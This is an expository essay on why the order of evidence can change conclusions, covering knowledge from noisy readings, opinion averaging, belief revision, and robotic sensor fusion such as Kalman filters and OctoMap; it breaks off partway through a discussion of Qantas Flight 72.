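Under Intersectivism and Centrism, the possible values always form an unbroken range, but Probabilism allows gaps. These can arise when an instrument is usually right or nearly right but, when it goes badly wrong, is almost as likely to make a very large error as a moderate one. In the paper's example, readings of 1 and 5 give the values 1 to 5 probabilities of 32.4%, 17.1%, 1.2%, 17.1% and 32.4%. The value 3 is the least likely because both readings would then be flukes, each with a chance of about 1%, whereas only one would be a fluke if the value were 1 or 5.

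With g = 0.7 and s = 2/3, and a true value of 1, the same instrument gives these results:

| Readings | Possible after the first | Possible after the second |
|---|---|---|
| 1, then 1 | 1, 2 | 1 |
| 1, then 5 | 1, 2 | 1, 2, 4, 5 |
| 5, then 1 | 1, 2, 3, 4, 5 | 1, 2, 4, 5 |

A second reading of 1 adds knowledge. If a reading of 5 follows a reading of 1, the agent no longer knows that the value is at most 2, but still knows that it isn't 3. If the reading of 5 comes first, the agent ends with the same knowledge without having lost any.

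Centrism does badly here. If the value is 3, m = 2, and the readings are 1 and 5, Centrism lets the agent rule out 1 and 5, the two most probable values. Under Probabilism, an agent can never rule out a value that is at least as probable as the true one, so an agent with these unlucky readings knows nothing.

Whether there is a gap depends on how the errors arise. Goldstein and Hawthorne compare two thermometers, one reading 20 and the other 80, with a hundred people guessing the number of jelly beans in a jar. One of the thermometers is probably broken, so the temperature is more likely to be near 20 or near 80 than near 50. Guesses about jelly beans can easily be far off in either direction, so a number between two of them may be plausible.

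### How the rules compare

| | Intersectivism | Centrism | Probabilism |
|---|---|---|---|
| Is the final result independent of order? | Yes | Yes | Yes, if the error rates don't depend on a reading's position |
| Can knowledge be lost? | No | Yes | Yes |
| Do repeated accurate readings add knowledge? | No | Yes | Often, depending on the error rates |
| Can a middle value be ruled out while values on both sides stay possible? | No | No | Yes |

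I think Probabilism is the best of the three, because in it both gaining and losing knowledge depend on what the readings make probable. Intersectivism is order-independent only because later readings never remove knowledge. In Centrism they can, but the mean is a good summary of the readings only for some kinds of error.

One kind of error follows a bell curve with a known spread. For a quantity that varies continuously, every exact value has a probability of zero, so Goldstein and Hawthorne suggest ranking values by the height of the probability curve instead. Goodman and Salow (2021) develop a similar account in *Knowledge from Probability*. On that account, with a threshold of about 95%, an agent believes the value is within two standard deviations of a reading, which matches statisticians' confidence intervals.

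If the standard deviation is 2.5 degrees, one accurate reading of 20 leaves open temperatures from 15 to 25, as in Williamson's model. Four readings of 20 halve the width of the curve and leave open 17.5 to 22.5. Centrism, with m = 5, would leave open 18.75 to 21.25.

The account in *Knowledge from Probability* also allows agents to lose beliefs without being surprised. Suppose someone will flip a fair coin until it lands heads, and the threshold is 99%. At the start, an agent believes that this will take at most seven flips, which has a probability of 99.2%. After the first flip lands tails, the agent believes only that it will take at most eight. A first flip of tails was consistent with everything the agent believed, so this is a counterexample to Preservation, the principle Salow considers as part of a solution to the dogmatism puzzle.

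### What Probabilism takes for granted

Probabilism is order-independent if the readings are conditionally independent and have the same error rates throughout, because the probabilities it uses then commute, as the valve robot's did. But suppose the water is equally likely to be at 20 or 80, and a thermometer's first reading is right 90% of the time and its second only 60%. Readings of 20 and then 80 favour 20 by 6 to 1, and the reverse order favours 80 by the same odds. This violates Commutativity as Goldstein and Hawthorne define it, but the agent is right to reach different conclusions, because a 20 on the more reliable reading is different evidence from a 20 on the less reliable one. Commutativity is a reasonable requirement for this thermometer only if each reading keeps its reliability when the order changes.

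Conditional independence is a simplifying assumption in the examples, and Goldstein and Hawthorne don't regard it as essential to the theory. Without it, repeated readings would often add less information, because the same source of error, such as steam, could affect them all.

The error rates are harder to do without. The agent need not know them, because the model describes what the agent can know without assuming that it reasons about probabilities. But there must be some correct set of probabilities, and Goldstein and Hawthorne leave open where they come from. These probabilities might measure how strongly the evidence supports each value, or how reliable the agent's senses are in its environment. If they measure reliability, a robot whose thermometer is worse than its specification may know less than its calculations suggest. The robot's designers also have to supply the thresholds g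 and s, for which the theory gives no particular values.

Probabilism also depends on how the model divides up the possibilities. In the first five-value example, an agent whose true value is 2 can rule out 4. Suppose the model distinguished two ways for the value to be 1, each with a probability of 15%. Each would then be as probable as 4, so the agent could no longer rule out 4. Goodman and Salow deal with this by making knowledge relative to a question. If the question is "What is the value?", the two ways for it to be 1 count as one answer, with a probability of 30%. They think further research is urgently needed on how context determines the question.

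Lotteries raise a different difficulty for Probabilism. Goldstein and Hawthorne describe a lottery with 100 tickets. Ticket 1 has a 10% chance of winning, tickets 2 to 90 have about 0.91% each, and tickets 91 to 100 have about 0.9% each. Suppose ticket 1 is going to win and g is 0.9. The first 90 tickets have a total probability of about 91%, so Probabilism implies that someone holding ticket 97 knows it will lose, while someone holding ticket 45 doesn't. Intuitively, neither holder knows that their ticket will lose.

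Goodman and Salow find a similar problem in their own account, and suggest that an agent should rule out a possibility only if it is also much less likely than the actual one. That would help if the actual winner had only slightly more tickets than the others, but not here with a threshold of 90%, because ticket 97 is less than a tenth as likely to win as ticket 1. For such cases, Goldstein and Hawthorne suggest ranking possibilities by a normality that doesn't reduce to probability, and using probability only to decide how far down the ranking the agent's knowledge must extend.

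## Keeping conclusions and discarding evidence

The three rules for noisy readings all work from the complete list of readings. Many agents instead store only a conclusion, such as an average, a belief or a range of probabilities, and update it when new evidence arrives. This is probably the most common source of order effects, because the stored conclusion often lacks information that the next update needs.

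### Averaging with one person at a time

Suppose an agent is 90% confident of a claim. It consults two equally reliable people, one 50% confident and the other 10% confident, and after each consultation it moves its confidence halfway towards that person's.

| Order of meetings | Start | After one | After both |
|---|---|---|---|
| 50%, then 10% | 90% | 70% | 40% |
| 10%, then 50% | 90% | 50% | 50% |

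The 70% in the first row already combines two opinions, but the agent can't tell this from the number, so it gives the 70% the same weight as the next single opinion.

As Anna's meetings about the cinema showed, this is a problem for conciliatory views of disagreement, according to which people should compromise in this way. Gardiner shows that the problem also arises when people don't move exactly halfway. For example, an agent that gives its own opinion double weight ends at 54% in one order and 59% in the other. The problem also arises without probabilities. Someone who thinks a bear is 100 metres away, and splits the difference with people who say 80 and 120, ends at 105 metres if they hear 80 first and 95 if they hear 120 first.

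Defenders of conciliation could reply that the evidence differs between the two orders, because the agent's own confidence at each meeting is part of its evidence. Gardiner objects that a person who believed something at random would then have evidence for it. Another reply is that the size of each disagreement is evidence, since a very large gap may be a reason to trust the other person less. But order still matters when the gaps are small. An agent at 50% that meets people at 40% and 60% ends at 52.5% if it meets the person at 40% first, and at 47.5% if it meets the person at 60% first.

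Pooling all the opinions at once, as Anna could have done, gives 50% here. Gardiner points out that the agent can get the same result one meeting at a time if it keeps track of how many opinions are in its average. After the first meeting in the top row, the agent stores "70%, from two opinions". When it meets the person at 10%, it computes (2 × 70% + 10%) / 3, or 50%. In the other order, it computes (2 × 50% + 50%) / 3, which is also 50%.

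Gardiner's doubt that people form opinions this way has less force against a machine, which can easily store a second number.

Another option is to combine the opinions by multiplication. Easwaran, Fenton-Glynn and colleagues (2016), in *Updating on the Credences of Others*, propose a rule they call Upco. When people with probabilities p and q meet, both move to:

pq / [pq + (1 − p)(1 − q)]

This amounts to multiplying their odds. The agent at 90% has odds of 9, and the other two people have odds of 1 and 1/9, so the product is 1, or 50%, in either order. The agent doesn't need a count because the rule requires it to keep only its current odds.

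Upco can make people more confident than any of them was at the start. Two people who are each 80% confident both move to 94%. That makes sense if they started out undecided and each found separate evidence, but not if both read the same report. Easwaran and colleagues present the rule as a shortcut for agents who can't work out the full Bayesian answer, and they offer a modified version for people who share background knowledge. According to the 2024 paper *Updating on the evidence of others*, Dietrich showed that when the opinions concern objective chances, Upco in effect adds the other person's evidence to one's own.

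### Averaging before or after new evidence

Averaging and ordinary conditioning can also give different results depending on which comes first. *Conciliatory Views on Peer Disagreement and the Order of Evidence Acquisition* (Weber, 2021) gives an example in which two detectives, Richard and Siena, are investigating a murder. Let H be the claim that the butler did it, and E the claim that the gardener saw the butler in the billiard room just before the crime.

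| | P(E) | P(H & E) | P(H given E) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Richard | 1/2 | 1/4 | 1/2 |
| Siena | 1/3 | 1/4 | 3/4 |
| Average of the first two columns | 5/12 | 1/4 | 3/5 |

If the detectives learn E and then average their probabilities for H, they get 62.5%, halfway between 1/2 and 3/4. If they average first and then learn E, they get 60%.

The two orders give different answers because, when the detectives average last, they discard how likely each of them had thought E was. Richard gave E a probability of 1/2 and Siena gave it 1/3, so Richard predicted it better by 3 to 2. If they kept those probabilities, they could weight their final opinions in that proportion and get (3 × 50% + 2 × 75%) / 5, or 60%, the same answer as when they average first.

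Weber argues that order can still matter for a good reason, because discovering that an equally competent person disagrees casts doubt on how one evaluated the earlier evidence. Detectives who interview the gardener separately and then compare views also learn how the other interpreted the interview, which they wouldn't learn by comparing views beforehand. Weber therefore generally recommends comparing views last. This defence doesn't violate order-independence, because the detectives have different total evidence in the two orders. It also doesn't cover the numerical case, where they have already compared their opinions of E and of H & E, and so know what each would conclude from E.

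### Belief revision and the biased bag

An agent loses more information if it stores only its beliefs, without probabilities. The AGM theory, which Carlos Alchourrón, Peter Gärdenfors and David Makinson published in 1985, is the standard theory of how such an agent should change its mind. An AGM agent always accepts new information and keeps as many of its old beliefs as it consistently can. If the new information is consistent with all its old beliefs, the agent keeps them all and adds the information and whatever follows from it.

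If the new information conflicts with its beliefs, the agent has to give something up, and the theory allows many ways of choosing what. As Hunter and Delgrande (2011) describe in *Iterated Belief Change Due to Actions and Observations*, every AGM method is equivalent to ranking the possible states of the world by plausibility, with the states the agent considers possible at the top, and moving to the most plausible states in which the new information is true.

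The rule that consistent information never removes a belief resembles Preservation, the principle that fails in the example of the repeatedly flipped coin. Goodman and Salow's *Belief revision normalized* gives another counterexample to Preservation, called Bias Detection. A bag contains either five red and five black balls, or six red and four black. Someone repeatedly draws a ball, notes its colour and puts it back. After enough draws from the bag with six red balls, they can normally tell that it is biased.

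The draw that first gives the person enough evidence to believe the bag is biased must be red. Suppose the next ball is black. This is consistent with their belief, since a biased bag gives a black ball 40% of the time. But the red draw multiplies the odds of bias by 0.6/0.5, or 1.2, and the black draw multiplies them by 0.4/0.5, or 0.8, so together they multiply the odds by 0.96. The evidence for bias is now weaker than it was before the red draw, when it was too weak to support the belief, so the person should give up the belief. AGM forbids this because the black draw was consistent with the belief.

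For illustration, suppose a robot starts at 50% and believes that the bag is biased whenever the probability is above 60%.

| Draws | After 1 | After 2 | After 3 | After 4 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Red, red, red, black | 55% | 59% | 63% | 58% |
| Black, red, red, red | 44% | 49% | 54% | 58% |

In the first order, the robot forms the belief after the third red ball and loses it after the black one. In the second, it never forms the belief. The robot ends at 58% in both orders, without the belief, but a robot that acted as soon as it believed something would act only in the first.

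Now suppose the robot forms beliefs in the same way, but keeps only those beliefs and revises them using AGM. After seeing three red balls, it stores "the bag is biased". A black ball seen next doesn't contradict this, so the robot keeps the belief. If the black ball comes first, the robot ends without the belief, even though it has still seen three red balls and one black ball.

A higher threshold doesn't remove the problem. With a threshold of 95%, the robot would need 17 red balls in a row, which would raise its confidence to 95.7%. One black ball would then lower it to 94.7%, below the threshold again.

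Goodman and Salow don't themselves accept the view that people should believe whatever is probable enough, because it can lead to inconsistent beliefs. On that view, someone could believe of each ticket in a large lottery that it will lose, and also believe that one will win. Goodman and Salow agree with AGM that a person's beliefs at any one time should be consistent and include everything that follows from them.

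Their solution is to separate evidence, which only accumulates, from belief. If E is the set of possibilities that the evidence leaves open and the agent learns p, the new set is E ∩ p. The agent then works out its beliefs afresh from the new set, ruling out any possibility that is sufficiently less normal than another in the set. The agent can lose a belief at this step even though it keeps all its evidence.

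Like ordinary conditioning, this procedure is order-independent when the agent learns the same propositions. In the bag example the propositions differ slightly, because drawing a black ball first is a different event from drawing one fourth. But the two sequences support bias equally, so they should lead to the same belief about the bag, and the agent doesn't need to check whether it already held that belief.

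### Letting the latest report win

AGM agents also have trouble with reports that contradict each other. They always accept new information, so an agent that hears "closed" and then "open" ends up believing the valve is open, and one that hears the reports in the opposite order ends up believing it is closed. The Darwiche-Pearl postulates, a well-known set of conditions for repeated revision from 1997, require that when a later report contradicts an earlier one, the agent end with the beliefs it would have had if it had heard only the later report.

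*Belief revision by examples* (2014) distinguishes revision, which treats new information as more reliable than old, from merging, which treats all sources as equally reliable. Preferring new information makes sense for a valve that may have moved, but not for one that is fixed. Friedman and Halpern, in *Modeling Belief in Dynamic Systems Part II*, argue that revision should use propositions whose truth doesn't change, such as "the block was on the table at time 0". A report about such a proposition isn't more likely to be true just because it arrived last.

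Hunter and Delgrande offer a more general method. The agent ranks each observation by reliability. If observations conflict, it discards only as many as it must to make the rest consistent, and prefers to keep the more reliable ones. One option is to rank observations by how recent they are. Hunter and Delgrande do this for convenience, but note that others have criticised it. If the ranks instead reflect the quality of the sources, and the world does not change, the order in which observations arrive makes no difference.

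But this works only if the agent keeps the observations it discards. Suppose it receives three reports about a valve and a pump:

- A good sensor reports that the valve is closed.
- A poor sensor reports that the valve is open and the pump is on.
- An excellent sensor reports that the valve is open.

The excellent and poor sensors' reports form the most reliable consistent set, so the agent should believe that the valve is open and the pump is on. If it receives the reports in the order listed and deletes whatever it rejects, it deletes the poor sensor's report after comparing it with the good sensor's. It then rejects the good sensor's report in favor of the excellent sensor's and has no information left about the pump. If it receives the reports in reverse order, it keeps that information. The sensors' ranks are the same in both orders, and the difference comes entirely from the deletion.

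Friedman and Halpern avoid this kind of loss by defining the agent's state as everything it has observed. In their example, someone tests a circuit and remembers every result. If the faults don't change, the possible sets of faulty parts are those consistent with all the results, regardless of the order of the tests. They show that belief revision can then work much like conditioning an initial plausibility ranking on the observations.

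An agent may need its earlier beliefs even when it makes only one observation. Hunter and Delgrande describe someone who dips what they believe is litmus paper into a beaker, expecting it to turn red in an acid or blue in a base. The paper stays white. If the person stored only the belief "the paper is now red or blue litmus paper" and revised it to fit the white colour, they might conclude that they were holding white litmus paper, which is impossible after the dip. They should instead work out which starting conditions could have led to white paper and revise their original belief to "this was never litmus paper". They then reason forward through the dip and conclude, correctly, that they don't know what is in the beaker.

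### Ranges of probability

Some systems give each claim a range of probabilities instead of an exact one. In Dempster-Shafer theory, a belief function sets the lower bound and a matching plausibility function sets the upper bound. Fagin and Halpern (1990), in *A new approach to updating beliefs*, propose updating these bounds by taking every probability distribution that fits them, conditioning each one on the new evidence, and using the lowest and highest results as the new bounds. They find that the order of these updates can change the result, because the bounds lose information about how the probabilities of different claims are related.

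For example, a leak is in the left valve, the right valve, the pump or the gauge. Each valve has a probability of 1/3. The pump and the gauge share the remaining 1/3, but the robot doesn't know how it is divided between them. The robot then learns that the leak isn't in the gauge, and that it is in one of the valves.

| Order | Left valve after one item | Left valve after both |
|---|---|---|
| "Not the gauge", then "one of the valves" | 33% to 50% | 40% to 60% |
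| "One of the valves", then "not the gauge" | 50% | 50% |

The correct final answer is 50%, since the two valves were always equally likely. After learning that the leak isn't in the gauge, the robot gives each valve a range of 33% to 50%. These ranges allow the left valve to be at 50% while the right one is at 33%, although the valves were equally likely in every distribution the robot started with. By keeping only the ranges, the robot has lost that fact, which it needs for the next update. If it had kept the whole set of distributions, it would have reached 50% in either order.

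Arthur Dempster's older rule for updating belief functions does commute, and gives 50% here. But it has another fault, which Fagin and Halpern illustrate with a well-known puzzle. A jailer will execute two of three prisoners, a, b and c, and has chosen the one to spare at random. Prisoner a asks for the name of someone else who will die, and the jailer truthfully answers "b". If a is to be spared, the jailer could have named either b or c, and a doesn't know how the jailer would choose. So a's chance of survival could be anything from 0 to 1/2. Dempster's rule gives 1/2, which would be right only if the jailer always named b when possible. The rule gets order-independence by assuming something the evidence doesn't support.

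### What a summary has to preserve

A summary of some data is a sufficient statistic for a question if, given the summary, the rest of the data is no further help in answering it. In the bag example, r red draws and b black ones multiply the odds of bias by 1.2^r × 0.8^b. So r and b are sufficient for deciding which bag it is, and the robot can forget the order of the draws.

An agent that updates step by step also needs a way of merging each new item with its summary. Writing ⊕ for this operation, the order of the items makes no difference if:

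- x ⊕ y = y ⊕ x
- (x ⊕ y) ⊕ z = x ⊕ (y ⊕ z)

Adding counts, multiplying odds and intersecting sets all meet both conditions. Halfway averaging meets only the first, so the order can affect the result once a third person joins. Storing a total and a count removes this problem. The three opinions in the first example become (0.9, 1), (0.5, 1) and (0.1, 1), which add up to (1.5, 3) in any order, an average of 50%.

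Sequential updating is therefore order-independent, and loses nothing relevant, if the stored summary is a sufficient statistic that merges symmetrically. Neither condition is enough for good beliefs on its own. A robot that stored only its highest temperature reading would end with the same number whatever order the readings came in, but it would throw away most of its evidence. An agent with a complete record would lose no evidence, but it could still give too much weight to the last entry.

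| Task | Summary that is too small | Summary that is enough |
|---|---|---|
| Averaging opinions | The current average | The total and the number of opinions |
| Identifying the bag | "The bag is biased" | The numbers of red and black draws |
| Using ranked reports | The reports accepted so far | Every report with its rank |
| Locating the leak | A range for each part | The full set of probability distributions |

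Whether a summary is sufficient depends on the question and on what could have happened. If someone might have swapped the bags halfway through, the robot needs a record of when the black balls were drawn. If a draw might turn out to be misrecorded, it needs the individual draws. A language-model agent that replaces its record of a task with a short summary has the same problem, because its designer can't foresee every later question.

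Even the total and count can fail when agents pass opinions on to each other. Suppose the person at 50% has already consulted the person at 10%, and they have settled on 30%. The agent at 90% counts this as two opinions and moves to (90% + 2 × 30%) / 3, or 50%. If it then meets the person at 10% and counts that opinion again, it falls to (3 × 50% + 10%) / 4, or 40%. Gardiner points out that the agent would have to know who its sources had consulted, as well as how many people. The record of where an opinion came from and whom it passed through is called its provenance. If the agent stores each person's name with their original opinion, it can recognise the 10% as one it already has, and stay at 50%.

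## How machines combine sensor readings

A robot can estimate a fixed quantity from two running totals without keeping the individual readings, so the order of the readings doesn't affect the estimate. Working systems also have to handle faulty sensors, changing surroundings and late data. Many of the steps engineers add to deal with these problems make the order matter again, sometimes for good reason.

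### Adding up precision

Suppose each reading has its own independent error, which follows a bell curve (a Gaussian distribution) with a known standard deviation. The precision of a reading is 1 divided by the square of that standard deviation, so halving the spread quadruples the precision. If the robot starts with no opinion about the true value r, a reading x with standard deviation σ gives each possible value a weight proportional to:

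exp[−(r − x)² / 2σ²]

To combine several readings, the robot multiplies their weights, which adds the exponents. The sum is again a quadratic in r, so the result is another bell curve, with:

Total precision = 1/σ₁² + … + 1/σₙ²

Estimate = (x₁/σ₁² + … + xₙ/σₙ²) / total precision

Say one thermometer reads 20 degrees with a standard deviation of 1, and another reads 22 with a standard deviation of 2. Their precisions are 1 and 0.25, which add to 1.25. The readings multiplied by their precisions are 20 and 5.5, which add to 25.5. The estimate is 25.5 / 1.25, or 20.4 degrees, with a standard deviation of 0.89, whichever reading came first. The robot needs to keep only the totals, 25.5 and 1.25, and can add to them when a third reading arrives. If the two thermometers share a source of error, though, the total precision is too high.

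Robots that build maps do the same kind of addition on a larger scale. In simultaneous localization and mapping (SLAM), a robot has to work out both where it has been and what is around it. The textbook *Principles of Robot Autonomy* (Gammelli, Lorenzetti and colleagues, 2026) explains that each measurement contributes one factor to a joint probability, and each factor involves only a few of the unknowns. Nearly all modern SLAM systems are built on programs that represent the problem this way, as a "factor graph". If the errors are Gaussian, finding the most probable path and map means minimising a sum of squared errors with one term per measurement, and that sum is the same whatever order the measurements came in.

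Order-independence is harder to keep if the robot discards each measurement after using it and the measurements are not direct readings of the unknown quantity. Suppose a robot is estimating the side of a square plate, starting from an estimate of 1 metre with a standard deviation of 1 metre. One sensor measures the side as 3 metres, with a standard deviation of 1 metre, and another measures the area as 9 square metres, with a standard deviation of 1 square metre. The extended Kalman filter, a common method, replaces the curve relating side to area with its tangent at the current estimate.

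| Method | Estimate after one reading | Estimate after both |
|---|---|---|
| Extended Kalman filter, side first | 2.0 m | 3.1 m |
| Extended Kalman filter, area first | 4.2 m | 4.0 m |
| Least squares on everything at once | | 2.9 m |

When the area measurement comes first, the filter draws its line at 1 metre. On that line, each extra metre of side adds only 2 square metres, so an area 8 square metres larger than expected implies a side about 4 metres longer. When the side measurement comes first, the filter draws the line at 2 metres, where it fits better. Gammelli and colleagues warn that linearising repeatedly around a single estimate can also make a filter understate its uncertainty. Methods that keep the old measurements can redraw every line whenever new data improve the estimate.

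### Gates, means and medians

The precision formula gives every reading its full weight, so one wild reading can shift the estimate by any amount. A common defence is a gate, which accepts a reading only if it is close enough to the predicted value. Gammelli and colleagues describe the use of gates when a robot matches a new measurement to a known landmark. Gates usually measure closeness by the Mahalanobis distance, which for a single number is the difference between the reading and the estimate, divided by the standard deviation of that difference.

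For example, a robot receives the readings 20, 20, 30, 30 and 30, each with a standard deviation of 1, and its gate rejects any reading more than three standard deviations from the current estimate. The robot accepts the first two, which puts its estimate at 20 with a standard deviation of 0.71. The first reading of 30 is 10 away from that estimate, or 8.2 standard deviations when the uncertainties of the estimate and the reading are combined. The robot rejects it, and rejects the other two for the same reason. If the readings arrive in reverse order, the robot accepts the three readings of 30 and rejects both readings of 20.

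| Method | 20, 20, 30, 30, 30 | 30, 30, 30, 20, 20 |
|---|---|---|
| Three-sigma gate | 20 | 30 |
| Mean | 26 | 26 |
| Median | 30 | 30 |

The gate rejects readings because they disagree with an estimate from the earliest readings. It also keeps no record of the rejected readings, so the robot ends up with a confident estimate of 20 even though most of its readings were 30.

The mean and the median both avoid this. The mean of 26 is at least four standard deviations from every reading, so it is probably wrong whichever group of readings is right. The median matches the majority, and the size of an error hardly affects it. If the last 30 were 3,000, the mean would rise to 620 and the median would stay at 30. But if one fault caused all three readings of 30, the median is wrong in every order. The median also takes more memory, because it can't be calculated from the medians of smaller groups.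 The median of 20, 20 and 30 is 20, and the median of 30 and 30 is 30, but those two results aren't enough to find the median of all five readings.

A robot that stores its readings can reject outliers regardless of the order in which the readings arrived. Gammelli and colleagues describe replacing the squared error with a robust loss, which limits how much a badly fitting measurement can add to the total. Suppose the limit is 9 per reading, which is the squared error at three standard deviations. An estimate of 20 then has a total loss of 27, from the three readings of 30, and an estimate of 30 has a total loss of 18, so 30 is the better estimate in either order.

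The robot still has to find the estimate with the lowest total loss. Most solvers improve a starting guess in small steps, and a solver that starts at 20 stays there because a small step doesn't change the losses that have already reached the limit. If the starting guess comes from the earliest readings, the result depends on the order of the readings.

A gate also does less lasting damage if the robot allows for changes in temperature. Suppose the robot adds 1 to the variance of its estimate (the square of the standard deviation) between readings, because the temperature may have drifted. Each rejection then leaves the robot less certain and widens the gate. After two readings of 20, the robot rejects nine readings of 30 in a row, then accepts the tenth, and its estimate jumps to 29.1.

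Particle filters can lose a true hypothesis before the readings that support it arrive. They represent a belief as a set of guesses, called particles, and weight each one by how well it fits the readings. They then redraw the set at random, which tends to copy guesses with high weights and drop those with low weights. Gammelli and colleagues note that only a few distinct hypotheses may remain after a long run. If early readings reduce a true hypothesis to 1% of the total weight and the robot independently redraws 100 particles, there is about a 37% chance that none will represent it. Later readings can't restore a hypothesis that has no particles, although the same readings might have preserved it if they had come first.

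### Maps that limit their own confidence

*OctoMap* (Hornung, Wurm and colleagues, 2013) describes an open-source program for building three-dimensional maps. The program divides space into small cubes, called voxels, and stores the log-odds that each one is occupied. A laser beam that ends in a voxel (a hit) adds 0.85 to the voxel's log-odds, and a beam that passes through (a miss) subtracts 0.4. These figures use natural logarithms and correspond to probabilities of 70% and 40%.

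So far this is ordinary addition, and order-independent. But OctoMap also keeps the total between −2 and 3.5, or probabilities of 12% and 97%. Starting from 0, ten hits and ten misses can then give very different results:

| Order | Log-odds without limits | Log-odds with limits | Probability with limits |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ten hits, then ten misses | 4.5 | −0.5 | 38% |
| Ten misses, then ten hits | 4.5 | 3.5 | 97% |
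| Alternating, starting with a hit | 4.5 | 3.1 | 96% |

In the first row, the total reaches its ceiling at the fifth hit, so the other five hits add nothing. The ten misses then take it below zero. If the robot treats any voxel above 50% as an obstacle, it would drive through the voxel in the first row and avoid it in the other two.

In the earlier notation for merging evidence, addition with limits still satisfies x ⊕ y = y ⊕ x, but the result now depends on how the values are grouped. With an upper limit of 3.5, adding 3 and 3 gives 3.5, and subtracting 2 leaves 1.5. Combining the second 3 with the −2 first gives 1, and adding that to the first 3 gives 4, which is reduced to 3.5.

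Hornung and colleagues deliberately adopted the limits from an earlier proposal by Yguel and others. Without limits, a voxel that the robot has seen empty many times needs a comparable number of hits before the map shows an obstacle there. If the robot had looked through an open doorway 1,000 times, the log-odds would be −400, and the map would need 471 hits to show that someone had shut the door. With the limits, it needs three. The limits also help the map clear old obstacles, so a parked car that drives away disappears after nine misses.

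The designers chose the numbers by experiment, for mostly static places that occasionally change. The limits also save memory, because the program can store eight neighbouring voxels as one once they have all reached the same limit. This helped to shrink maps by up to 44%.

This order-dependence is similar to that of the moving valve, where the older reading properly counted for less. An explicit model of change would also limit a robot's confidence. If the robot gave each voxel a 3% chance of changing between scans, it could never be more than 97% sure of a voxel's state before the next scan. OctoMap's limits approximate such a model with less computation, but they have drawbacks. Three false hits in an open doorway affect the map in the same way as a closed door, and a delayed scan is treated as the newest because the program updates the map in the order it processes scans.

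By contrast, Hornung and colleagues removed an order effect within a single sweep of the scanner. When a scanner sweeps a flat floor at a shallow angle, one beam may end in a voxel (a hit) and the next may pass through it (a miss). Counting both would leave holes in the mapped floor. OctoMap therefore treats the whole sweep as one observation, in which a hit overrides any misses in the same voxel, whichever came first.

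### Late readings of a moving target

The parts of a robot run at different speeds. In a drone described by Gammelli and colleagues, object detection runs at about 30 cycles a second, the three-dimensional map updates about twice a second, and the motion sensors may report 1,000 times a second. Each part uses the others' latest output. At 10 metres a second, a drone can fly about 5 metres between map updates.

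The standard method for tracking a moving target is the Kalman filter, which alternates between two steps. The prediction step carries the estimate forward to the time of the next reading and increases its uncertainty, because the target may have moved unexpectedly. The update step combines the prediction with the reading by adding their precisions.

Suppose a cart on a rail drifts by a random amount each second, with a variance of 1. A sensor whose readings also have a variance of 1 reads 20 metres, then 24 a second later. The filter starts at 20 with a variance of 1, which grows to 2 by the time of the second reading. The new reading has half the variance of the prediction, so the estimate moves two thirds of the way to it, to 22.67. If the network delays the reading of 20 until after the 24, and the filter treats it as a new reading made a second after the 24, the estimate ends at 21.33.

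Engineers call the delayed reading an out-of-sequence measurement. If the filter has the time of the reading, it can correct for the delay. The reading of 20 is one second old, so its variance as an estimate of the cart's current position is 2, with 1 from the sensor and 1 from the drift. The filter therefore gives it half the weight of the 24 and gets 22.67, the same result as processing the readings in the order the sensor made them.

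This shortcut fails when there are several old readings. Suppose the sensor also read 20 a second before the first reading, so the sequence is 20, 20, 24. Processing the readings in order gives 22.5. Discounting each old reading separately, by its own age, gives 22.18. If the cart moved 2 metres in the last second, both old readings miss that movement, so their errors are correlated. Treating the errors as independent gives the old readings too much weight. *Weighted Information Filtering, Smoothing, and Out-of-Sequence Measurement Processing* (2020) identifies this kind of correlation as the main difficulty with late measurements. It proposes a filter whose result depends on when each measurement was valid, not on when it arrived.

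A more direct solution is to go back and redo the calculation. *Target Tracking via LiDAR-RADAR Sensor Fusion for Autonomous Racing* (2025) describes the procedure:

1. After every update, the system saves a snapshot of its estimates, together with the measurements it used, filed by time.
2. When a measurement arrives that is older than the current estimate, the system searches back for the last snapshot that predates it.
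3. The system restores that snapshot.
4. It then processes the late measurement and all the saved later ones in the order in which the sensors made them.

Redoing the calculation makes the result depend on the order of events rather than the order in which measurements arrive, even if the update includes a gate. It doesn't undo anything the vehicle did in the meantime. *Asynchronous Distributed Multi-Sensor Fusion Over Sensor Track Hypotheses* (2026) uses a related method that revises the history of estimates after each late measurement. In the linear case, this recovers exactly what the filter would have calculated if no measurement had been late.

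Both methods need memory, which is limited on a vehicle. *Recursive Distributed Collaborative Aided Inertial Navigation* (2024) describes keeping past measurements and estimates in a buffer of fixed size or duration. According to *On the Forgetting of Particle Filters* (2023), systems in practice ignore any measurement that arrives after a maximum delay. A measurement that just misses the cut-off is therefore ignored, even though it would have counted in full had it arrived slightly earlier. The harm is usually small, because drift makes old readings nearly irrelevant. Once the cart's filter has been running for a while, a reading's influence falls to about 38% of its previous value each second, so less than a ten-thousandth remains after ten seconds.

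All of this depends on accurate time stamps. Many vehicles now use neural networks to combine cameras with lidar, which measures distance by laser. *Temporal Misalignment Attacks against Multimodal Perception in Autonomous Driving* (2025) explains that standard software pairs camera and lidar data by time stamp, and that the fusion step assumes both sensors captured their data at nearly the moment of fusion. When this assumption fails, accuracy can drop. *AdaFlowLite* (2026) reports that arrival delays of about 33% reduced accuracy by 28.1% on nuScenes, a dataset of real driving.

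One remedy is to give the network the delay as an input. *Robust sensor fusion against on-vehicle sensor staleness* (2025) labels every lidar and radar point with its time offset from the camera image, and trains the network on artificial delays modelled on those in vehicle logs. The network became more robust to stale data and did no worse on synchronised data. Unlike the exact filters, though, it learns its corrections from examples, so it isn't guaranteed to correct properly for delays that differ from those in its training.

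### Qantas Flight 72

On 7 October 2008, an Airbus A330 flying from Singapore to Perth suddenly pitched nose-down at 37,000 feet, and did so again less than three minutes later. At least 110 of the 303 passengers and nine of the 12 crew were injured. The Australian Transport Safety Bureau's *In-flight upset* (2011) traces the dives to how the flight computers handled readings of the angle of attack, the angle at which the wings meet the air. If this angle is too large, an aircraft can stall.

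Three units supplied the flight computers with data. For most quantities, the computers used the median of the three values, which a single faulty unit can hardly affect. For the angle of attack, they used the mean of the left sensor and one of the two right-hand sensors. The right-hand sensors were close together on the fuselage, so in a sideslip both could be wrong in the same way. The median would then be one of their wrong readings, even if the left sensor was correct.

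To protect this mean from faults, the computers compared both of its readings with the median of all three. If either was too far away, the computers ignored them for 1.2 seconds and used the last valid value. A unit that stayed wrong for more than a second lost its vote for the rest of the flight. But when the 1.2 seconds were over, the computers accepted the next pair of readings without comparing them with the median or limiting how fast the value could change. What a second brief spike did therefore depended on its timing:

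| Timing of the second spike | Effect |
|---|---|
| Starts and ends within the 1.2 seconds | None |
| Present when the 1.2 seconds end | The computers accept it |
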